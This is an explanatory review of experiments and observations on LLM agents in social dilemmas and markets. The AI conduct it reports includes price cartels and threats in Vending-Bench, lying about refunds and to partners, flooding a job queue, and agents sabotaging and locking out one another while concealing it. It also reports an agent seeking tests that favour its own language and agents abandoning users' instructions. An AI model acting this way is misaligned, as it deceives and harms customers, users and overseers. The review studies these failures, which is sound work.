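People may give their agents selfish instructions if they see others profit from doing so. Willis and colleagues studied this with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies in the public goods game, the game in which a disaster strikes unless enough agents contribute, and the game with a stock that regrows. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

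The model described its strategy in words and then turned the description into a program. There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, which made 9,216 programs in total. These programs could play in large groups without calling the model again.

To see how the instructions affected the programs, the researchers ran each one against every possible sequence of choices by three other players over seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Gemini's typical collective strategy contributed only if all three other players had just contributed, while Claude's and GPT's usually needed only one.

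The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with different shares of selfish strategies. Every model's groups did worse as that share rose. In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups dropped sharply when only about 40% of the strategies were collective, and GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the lowest welfare possible. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish. Its selfish strategies contributed far more than the other models' did in every round except the last. A self-interested agent might do this to keep the others contributing.

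Some of the losses had little to do with selfishness. In the disaster game, welfare is highest if exactly half of the group contributes, and groups with mostly collective strategies contributed too much. In the game with a regrowing stock, groups of 64 Gemini strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective.

Finally, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy one another. After each set of games, every user compared earnings with another user chosen at random. The more that user had earned, the more likely the first was to adopt that user's model and attitude. They repeated this for 2,000 generations, with groups of either 4 or 64. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

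| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Regrowing stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups protect collective users because some contain no selfish users. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who may earn enough to attract imitators. A random group of 64 almost always contains both kinds, so its selfish users can exploit the collective ones and earn more than they do.

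Changing how strongly users responded to earnings altered the figures, but larger groups still did worse. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. More importantly, the researchers put the selfish attitude into the population themselves, which limits what the model can show about where self-interest comes from. Their results explain how the attitude could spread once some users ask for it, but give no evidence that it appears without such requests.

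### Overuse without an instruction to overuse

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a private goal but did not tell them to be selfish or to take as much as they could. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with surplus power by day and a shortage at night. Each user had its own battery and access to a shared reserve. Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply running throughout the run. They included a warning that heavily depleting the reserve would lower its future capacity "for everyone, including you". The agents could not communicate or see what the others took, and they did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

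The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full, as a fish stock does. Each round, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it on top of what they could supply themselves. The researchers held this need constant and varied only how fast the reserve could regrow. They then measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below half full. A gap of 0 in the table means that it never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty.

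| Model | Need equals fastest regrowth | Need 10% higher | Need 20% higher | Need 20% higher, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

When the reserve could regrow faster than the agents needed, the gap was zero for every model, so the prompt alone did not make the agents drain the reserve. In the harshest condition, with the normal amount of reasoning, they almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

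A small shortage set this off. The reserve could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh a round, 1.83 kWh less than the agents needed. Each agent could switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand a night, so at the start, cutting less than half a kilowatt-hour each would have closed the gap. Instead they kept drawing from the reserve. For each model, more than 93% of the expensive grid electricity that the agents had to use fell in the second half of the run.

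This differs from the usual tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by overusing the resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested agents would do with the same reserve. The agents would preserve it if they valued each round's electricity 5% less than the previous round's, but would drain it much as the language models had if they valued it 10% less. Electricity ten rounds away is worth 60% as much as electricity now at the first rate, and 35% as much at the second.

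The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, but they may instead have misunderstood how the reserve regrows, planned badly or failed to coordinate. The calculation is approximate because it considers only agents that draw, contribute and save in fixed proportions. It does show that self-interest alone was not enough to empty the reserve, since a more far-sighted agent with the same private goal would have held back.

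Among the models in the table, more reasoning helped only Gemini. It can even make cooperation less likely when selfishness does give an agent a higher payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. An agent that counts only its own payoff in a single round does best by free-riding, as in the earlier game with four agents.

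Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' design also included a way to punish. In that four-agent game, an agent gains 0.5 by withholding its contribution, so a fine of more than 0.5 would remove the incentive to withhold. But if imposing the fine lowers the punisher's own payoff, each agent does better to leave the punishing to others, just as it does better to withhold its contribution.

### A fair share, whatever the risk

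Agents in another experiment were much more generous. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a disaster could destroy everything the players had kept, and they knew the probability of this.

A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 unless the disaster strikes, so each keeps an average of 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. On average, the group keeps the most by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by just reaching the target when it is higher.

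Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

The test at zero risk rules out caution as an explanation for this. A player who dreads losing everything may prefer a certain 20 to a gamble worth 36, but at zero risk the players keep their savings whatever the pool contains. The money in the pool also helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others is a reason to pay. Four of the five models paid anyway. The table shows how much each player paid, first with the original prompt and then with a more neutral one, in which players were told that only their own final payoff mattered.

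| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, own payoff stated | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

For most of these models, the payments are better described as habit than as cooperation. Stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying for nothing, but they still paid the same at 10% risk as at 90%. Only GPT went from paying little to paying a fair share as the risk rose. When the researchers separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT which choice had the better average payoff, all three mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, even though Claude's and Gemini's payments in the game did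 not.

Games with scripted partners showed that the habit was not completely rigid. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five programs that always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4 or copied the group's average. The model achieved the best possible result in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best strategy was to contribute a fair share. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT almost stopped contributing once the target was either safe or out of reach, while Qwen and Grok continued. With partners that always contributed 4, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the pool had reached its target.

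In groups that mixed models, a small difference in how much one player contributed could sharply lower everyone's expected payoff. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If the five Gemini players contribute 20 units each and Qwen contributes 18, the pool is 118, which is 2 short of the target. At 90% risk, keeping those 2 units lowers Qwen's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and each Gemini player's from 20 to 2.

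Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were already enough. A self-interested player that had counted the pool would have paid when the group needed it, so Qwen's behavior only looked like free-riding. GPT came closer to real free-riding when it played with five Grok players, paying only 10.5 units while they paid far too much.

Huynh and colleagues also asked which models would spread if users copied higher earners. Within a group, whoever pays less earns more, so when the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen spread most. At 90% risk, the groups this selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the researchers picked the model at random. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, Gemini, which paid exactly its fair share, spread most at moderate and high risk.

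This result is compatible with that of Willis and colleagues, whose larger groups turned selfish, because the two studies enlarged different things. Willis and colleagues increased the number of players in each game, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept six players in each game. In a larger population, an agent that does slightly better than the rest of its group gains little if the group fails, because it also competes with agents from groups that succeeded.

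### Separating preferences from mistakes

If models contribute out of habit and overuse a resource that they need themselves, their choices don't reliably show what they value. Two self-interested agents that care equally little about a partner can also act differently. If the partner copies whatever an agent contributed in the previous round, an agent that looks ahead may contribute in order to be copied, while one that considers only the current round will not.

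Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. In their model, an agent values money as

(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff,

where *a* is its altruism, and it may also care about inequality and the environment. An agent with *a* = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with *a* = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight. A second set of numbers describes how well the agent decides. They cover how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how reliably it picks the better action, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. Abels and colleagues estimated both sets together from the choices of three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

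The researchers used 500 variants each of a public goods game, a game with a risk of loss and a game with a shared stock. The model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it was given. The researchers also gave it one-shot choices between ways of dividing money, like those economists use to measure people's preferences.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoff about equal weight in the one-shot choices, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Poor planning over several rounds cannot fully explain this difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models kept more for themselves than their one-shot choices predicted.

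Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing self-interest that nobody requested. It is also more consistent with the generous payments that Huynh and colleagues observed than it seems, since an agent that pays to prevent a loss for its own benefit can also protect its partner. But the finding depends on how well the model of decision-making fits, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a different mix of preferences and errors might explain the same choices. The partners were also scripts, and a language model may have less reason to consider its partner's earnings when the partner's rule is known.

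The models' estimated altruism in the games changed almost completely with their instructions. It averaged 0.05 when the researchers told them to value only their own payoff and 0.93 when told to value only the partner's. The models followed other instructions less consistently. Those told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game with a risk of loss but only 0.423 in the game with a shared stock.

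### What depends on the set-up

Researchers control every condition in these games, so they can change one and observe its effect. In the energy study, reserves that lasted and reserves that ran out differed only in how fast they replenished, so slower replenishment must have caused the difference. Estimating how often such results would occur outside the experiment is much harder.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt contained two hints at an equal split. Deleting both raised Qwen's average payment from 18.4 units to 34.7, while Gemini's stayed at 20. One rewording that kept all the rules lowered Grok's payment from 35.1 to 20.6. The energy study used a single prompt, and Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so nobody knows how much their results depend on wording.

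The stakes are also only numbers in a prompt. No one loses power when a reserve is drained, and no owner complains or switches off an agent that wasted 16 units. The stated goal has to substitute for a real interest, and Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk test shows that results can depend heavily on whether the prompt states a goal. A deployed agent's instructions may describe its task in detail without specifying what it should give up for others.

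Another difficulty is that the models' training text probably includes descriptions of the tragedy of the commons and the public goods game, so a model may simply give the textbook answer. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt even called the game a social dilemma. Their target of 120 units for six players over ten rounds also makes the equal split easy to find, whereas users of a shared computing service are seldom given a target or told how many users should divide it. GovSim's code has been public since its release, and later models may have better survival rates partly because the code was in their training data.

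Most of the experiments also used copies of one model, often a provider's cheaper version. Copies tend to make the same choices, which can help them meet a target exactly, as six Gemini players did every time. An open system would mix models from different providers, and results from groups of copies are weak evidence of how a group will do when one member skips the last payment.

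## Experiments with language models that compete or hold conflicting tasks

In the fisheries, energy reserves and disaster games, every agent stood to lose if the group failed. Researchers have also tested language models whose interests conflict more directly, either because they sell to the same customers or because their owners have given them tasks that cannot all be completed.

### Flooding a job queue

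Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of agents built on the company's Claude language models. In one, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

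The agents had the same incentive to escalate as the two programs competing for appointments on a booking site. At 30 requests a second, one program makes 108,000 requests an hour, and five would reach 2.4 million in under five hours.

Anthropic attributes much of the harm to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their version of the code the same name. One agent that asks too often might not overload a queue, but if one copy finds this attractive, most of the others probably will too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Rosenschein and Genesereth had proved that agents who know they reason alike will cooperate, but their proof depends on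 an arbiter who makes the deal binding.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models. It does not report how many jobs the queue accepted when agents asked less often, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Agents can also coordinate badly even when they share a goal. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game together. Copies of the oldest models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them.

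### Sellers that agree on prices

Anthropic also tested groups of three to eight agents in a standard pricing game, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. In this game, sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. If the product costs every seller 10, each has a reason to undercut any price above 10, so competition should drive profits to zero.

When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Calvano's pricing programs, which started with no knowledge of markets, took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices. Language models probably need less time because their training text already includes explanations of price wars.

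Even when they could not communicate directly, the sellers matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but equal prices are weak evidence of it, because full competition also drives sellers to the same price, their cost. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were, or whether the sellers punished price cuts, as Calvano's programs did.

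*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar game in which collusion was less regular. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could message each other. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise or stayed at 15 or above. One of five runs was collusive when the prompt simply told sellers to maximise profit, none of five when it also advised them to value long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to show that personality mattered. If the last two prompts had the same effect, chance alone would put all three of their collusive runs under the final prompt about one time in twelve.

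### Whose interest counts

A price agreement solves a social dilemma for the sellers because it stops them from undercutting one another until nobody makes a profit. Sellers who keep to the agreed price are therefore cooperating with one another, but buyers pay higher prices as a result.

Suppose the product costs the seller 10 and four buyers value it at 18, 16, 14 and 12. All four buy at a price of 10, but only the first two buy at 15.

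| Group | Gain at a price of 10 | Gain at a price of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 0 | 10 |
| Buyers | 20 | 4 |
| Everyone | 20 | 14 |

The agreement brings the sellers 10 and costs the buyers 16. Social welfare falls by 6, because the two buyers who drop out would have gained 4 and 2.

Suppose four buyers each value a product at 20, and its price rises from 10 to 15. All four would still buy it, so the sellers would gain 20, the buyers would lose 20, and social welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, would stay the same. The pricing game in *Emergent Risks* works like this, since a sale takes place in every round whatever the price. Anyone who claims that agents harmed "the group" therefore has to specify who belongs to it and how to combine their interests. Buyers are easy to forget in pricing experiments because they are often just a rule in the simulation.

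Another experiment in *Emergent Risks* raises the same question. Agents A, B and C each needed a shared processor for a six-hour stage of work and then a four-hour stage. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower price, and received $500 for completing that stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

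A went first, with B next in line. In four of six trials, A used its power to help C, and it never helped B. In several logs A described this as creating an ally, and C often helped A in return. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to alternate until both had finished. They used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not afford even its first stage. When each move cost $80, the alliance ended once A had finished and had nothing more to gain from it.

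B clearly lost, but the group may not have. Under the original order, all three agents would have completed the first stage in 18 hours, leaving two hours at the lower price, too few for anyone's second stage. At the higher price, that stage cost $600, and each agent had only $500. The alliance therefore finished two jobs instead of none, although the agents earned two $500 bonuses instead of three. The researchers count the result as a failure because one agent was shut out, which is a judgement about fairness more than total output.

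Bargaining can also change how a gain is divided or how large it is. In one test, a product cost the supplier 70 and was worth up to 150 to the purchaser, so a sale created a gain of 80. A supplier that knew the purchaser's limit captured up to 68% of that gain, leaving less for the purchaser. When the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, the two almost never agreed, and without a sale the whole 80 was lost. Each condition had only three runs, so the figures are rough.

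In another test, three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project, and they knew that the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed. One step carried a reward of 5 and the other two a reward of 1, though all three took the same time. The agents, whose prompts gave them a reward-seeking personality, kept waiting for someone else to take the low-reward steps. The project failed in all three runs, and no agent benefited.

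### False reports to a partner

In the grid experiment reported in *Emergent Risks*, one agent reports the values of cells to a partner who chooses first. Of 128 reported values, 72 (56%) were false, and the share ranged from 37.5% to 75% across the eight trials. In the most common false reports, the agent gave a cell worth 2 as worth 1, or the reverse.

In one round, the true values were 0, 1, 2 and −1, but the agent reported them as 0, 2, 0 and −1. Its partner took the cell that was really worth 1, and the agent took the one worth 2. If the agent had reported honestly, each would have taken the other's cell. The team scores 3 either way, so the lie only moves a point from the partner to the agent. The invented letter in the postmen example similarly shifted a mile of walking from one postman to the other.

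The agents' instructions were to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. An agent that follows these instructions exactly will accept any personal loss that helps the team, but it will also lie whenever lying raises its own score without lowering the team's. Very little self-interest is enough to motivate such a lie. Even an agent that values its partner's points at 99% of its own prefers lying, which gives it 2 points and its partner 1 (a value of 2 + 0.99 = 2.99), to honesty, which gives it 1 point and its partner 2 (a value of 1 + 1.98 = 2.98).

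Such lies can hurt the team if another agent relies on them. In another round, the agent reported a hazard worth −1 as a cell worth 1. Its partner happened to choose a different cell, but if it had trusted the report and gone there, the team's score would have fallen.

All eight trials gave the agent the same private objective, so the overall rate does not show how many false reports that objective caused. The pattern suggests that many were strategic, because swapping a 2 and a 1 hides the best cell from the partner.

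The partner had no other source of information, but Anthropic tested listeners that could compare overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. A second source helps only if the listener notices when the reports disagree. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing a route fell to 62%, while Mythos 5, a newer and more capable Claude model, stayed near 85%.

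### Three agents, one program, three languages

The clearest case of harm without hostile aims comes from another of Anthropic's experiments. Three copies of one Claude model each had the ordinary task of rewriting a server program from Python into another language. They had to work on the same program on a shared machine, but each had a different target language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours.

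Anthropic reports that when agents found their work overwritten, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although they could have asked whether someone else had a different assignment. This happened with every tested model. The agents began to interfere with each other's programs and access, protect their own work and conceal what they were doing, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

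At first, agents obstructed each other unintentionally, because installing one agent's version removed another's. This is an externality. The agent whose work had disappeared mistook it for an attack and responded with sabotage. The others then had real evidence of hostility, so the false belief became true. The misunderstanding had started an arms race of the kind that Jensen and Lesser call cycling.

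Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and classified the outcomes. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

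Agents running on the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before looking for a better solution, though in some episodes they later reversed this and agreed to a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. Anthropic thinks the older models did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

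A truce between agents does not necessarily serve their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to find which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. The 98% figure therefore measures peace among the agents, not how often users got what they wanted or had a say in the decision.

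### Whether deliberate sabotage is harm without intent

Once the agents started to sabotage one another, the harm was deliberate. They meant to stop the others' programs and knew that this would undo the others' work. But they were not malicious, because they harmed one another only to finish their own assignments.

The best evidence for this distinction is that many agents cleaned up their hostile code once they understood the conflict. An agent that wanted to hurt the others would have no reason to clean it up. In one episode, Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. Such comments are weaker evidence than behaviour, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for many actions.

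Rehák and colleagues classify an agent's behavior by whether the agent knows of a better alternative that it could choose with little or no loss to itself. For example, if three evenly matched agents fight until one wins, each has a one-in-three chance of finishing its task. If they instead ask a human to choose a language at random, each has the same chance and none of them damages the server.

An agent that doesn't know about the conflicting assignments cannot see this alternative, so any harm it does is unintentional in this sense. If it later understands the conflict and continues anyway, the harm becomes intentional. An agent that stops fighting while the others continue loses its chance of success. But an agent can usually send a message or ask for a decision without giving up its position, and this takes very little effort.

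The distinction affects what would prevent the harm. If the agents had known about each other's assignments from the start, they would have had less reason to suspect sabotage. Knowing the assignments would not deter a malicious agent and might help it choose a target.

Anthropic designed this conflict, tested its own models and classified the outcomes itself. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which a more cautious operator might not have allowed. Because all three agents were copies of the same model, they were likely to make the same wrong guess about one another, whereas a group of different models might have included one that asked a question before retaliating.

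### A community without benevolence

The experiments described so far varied the agents' tasks, information and models. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules the same and changed what the agents valued. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, in which benevolence means concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. Benevolence in this sense is broader than the benevolent agent assumption because it does not require agents to share goals.

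The simulated community had 25 copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each day, an agent chose one of three factories to work in and received an equal share of what that factory produced. It also had to consume about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. At first, the factories could together produce at most 25 units a day, and each approached its limit only when it had many workers, so resources were scarce from the start. Agents could give resources away, exchange messages and attack one another.

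When Zhang and colleagues used prompts to remove benevolence from every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising benevolence made it stable again. Emphasising power, another of Schwartz's values, kept the population low and correlated strongly with both betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). In one case, an agent without benevolence sent reassuring messages to a weaker neighbour before attacking it.

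The changes were often abrupt. Average population dropped sharply when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. For power, the sharp change came when about three quarters of the agents had it.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it tended towards collapse. The margin was 19 agents in the ordinary community and about 5 without benevolence. Removing power as a value also reduced the margin, to about 11, so values that seem selfish can also help the community. However, average output per agent fell from 1.3 to 1.2 units when benevolence became more common.

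Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes cooperative values more important for survival than they might be in a richer society. They also used GPT-5 to identify betrayal and deception in another language model's messages and actions, and the two models may share biases. They removed benevolence by instruction, much as Willis and colleagues prompted their agents to be selfish. Both studies therefore show what such agents do to a group, but not how an agent might come to lack benevolence without being instructed to.

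### Vending-Bench Arena and a change in training

Vending-Bench is a simulated business test by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its goal is to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the earlier Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The newsletter Inc. reports that when Opus 4.6 organised its cartel, its rivals included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, models from competing developers.

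Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 offers a partial explanation. Opus 4.7 had received training focused on business skills and on resisting agents that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it earned less. The table gives the final balances in the version without competitors, at two settings for how much the model reasons.

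| Model | High reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Part of the loss came from other agents taking advantage of the model. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The training had apparently taught useful caution and bargaining skill along with dishonesty.

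The evidence links the training more closely to lying than to cartels. The system card mentions dishonesty but not price-fixing. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement. This contradicts *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which Anderson writes that lying, cartels, threats and refused refunds all disappeared after the change. The two models may also differ in other ways, so a firmer test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of which received the training.

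Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it often seemed to be trying to avoid bad consequences, such as a penalty programmed into the simulation, rather than to protect customers. The older Sonnet 4.5 had instead cited ethics. In one run, Opus 4.8 noted that the rules did not forbid price coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. An agent that refuses only because it expects a penalty may collude when it doesn't expect one.

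The improvement did not last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, so a model could win without withholding refunds.

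Sol was less reliable towards its competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how it proposed a minimum price to the other sellers, then soon broke its word by selling below it. Its customers paid less as a result.

No real customer lost money in these runs, and Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. A model that is aware of this may treat a cartel as a permitted move in a game, so it might behave differently with real customers.

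## Deployed systems: what has been observed

When a deployed system goes wrong, people lose working time or pay more for what they buy. Observers of these systems can follow far more agents than any experiment includes, sometimes millions. But nobody can rerun the same system with one thing changed, and observers usually have to use traffic, prices or public records to infer what an agent or its owner wanted.

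### File-sharing networks

Gnutella, released in 2000, let people download music and other files directly from one another's computers. Each user's program, called a peer, passed on searches and sent out files if the user allowed it. Sharing used the user's bandwidth and brought nothing in return, so users had the same reason to withhold as players in the public goods game.

In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) modified a Gnutella program to record the messages that passed through it during 24 hours in August 2000. Peers that answered the network's routine check for whether they were online also reported how many files they offered. Of 33,335 peers, 66% offered none. The top 1% offered 37% of all files, and the top 20% offered 98%.

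Most peers that shared files did not help others find any, since 63% of them never answered a search. The number of files a peer offered was almost unrelated to the number of searches it answered. The busiest peer answered 3,436 searches while offering only 695 files.

Gnutella hid who had sent a search, so Adar and Huberman could not count each peer's downloads. Some peers that shared no files may not have downloaded any either. The 66% is therefore the share of peers that did not contribute, and it is an assumption that most of them were free-riding.

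Adar and Huberman argued that free-riding made the service worse in two ways, though they did not measure the effect. Each peer that shared files accepted only a limited number of downloads at once, so the few popular ones would reach their limit and refuse further requests. A search also travelled only a fixed number of steps. If it reached 1,000 peers and 66% of them had no files, only 340 could help, and every free rider that joined could push a peer with files out of range. They also noticed that some users of Napster, an earlier network, claimed to have slow modems when their connections were fast, so that others would download from someone else.

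Two measurements of free riding on Gnutella from 2005 disagree sharply. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that 85% of users were free riders and that the network's performance was getting worse. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, found that 15% were. Their program mapped about 2.2 million peers, then requested each one's file list. Another 4% of the peers they contacted kept their lists private.

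Part of the gap may come from the peers that Zhao and colleagues could not contact. They reached about 410,000 peers, or 19% of the total, because most of the others were behind firewalls or had already left. The true share of free-riders could be anywhere from 3%, if all the missing peers shared files, to 84%, if none did. The crawl took about six hours, which favoured peers that stayed online. Those peers were slightly more likely to free-ride than short-lived ones, so this bias does not explain the low figure.

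Zhao and colleagues suggest that free-riding fell because users had faster connections and the companies behind the software encouraged sharing. Faster connections would make contributing less of a burden on each user. Whatever the true rate of free-riding was, Gnutella had not collapsed as Adar and Huberman feared it might. Its population had tripled in a year to about 2 million, and its programs had adopted a more efficient way to search. A network can grow while many of its members contribute nothing, as long as enough others contribute.

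### Crawlers that gather training data

A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. AI developers use crawlers to collect text and images for training, and since 2024 the people who run public websites have complained about the load on their servers.

SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects, reported one of the worst cases. Its founder wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) that he was spending 20% to 100% of his working time each week dealing with crawlers, and that the site still had dozens of short outages a week. Important work was delayed by weeks or months. Some legitimate users were also affected, because his defences could not always distinguish them from bots.

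The load on a server depends on which pages a crawler requests. A code-hosting site can show every past change to a program as a web page, but its server has to build each page on request. If a project has 10,000 recorded changes and each page takes a tenth of a second to build, a crawler that opens them all uses about 17 minutes of processor time. Its operator could have copied the whole project, history included, with a single standard command, which is usually much less work for the host's server. But that command works only for code, while a crawler that follows every link works on any site, so the operator avoids writing special software by leaving the host's server to do the extra work.

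The same thing happens at a much larger site, the official code archive of the Linux operating system. *Creepy crawlies* (Willison, September 2026) quotes Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the archive, as saying that at any given moment 14 processor cores on its servers were doing nothing except building pages for scrapers. This took 336 hours of processor time a day, more than all legitimate use of the archive. Ryabitsev has compared "overscraping" to overfishing and overgrazing.

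Crawlers put extra load on Wikipedia by requesting unpopular pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, keeps copies of recently read articles in data centres around the world. Serving these copies takes few resources, but a request for an article that nobody has read lately has to go to a central data centre, which takes more. People mostly read popular articles, whereas crawlers request everything. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. If the two figures describe comparable traffic, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely to be resource-intensive as a person's.

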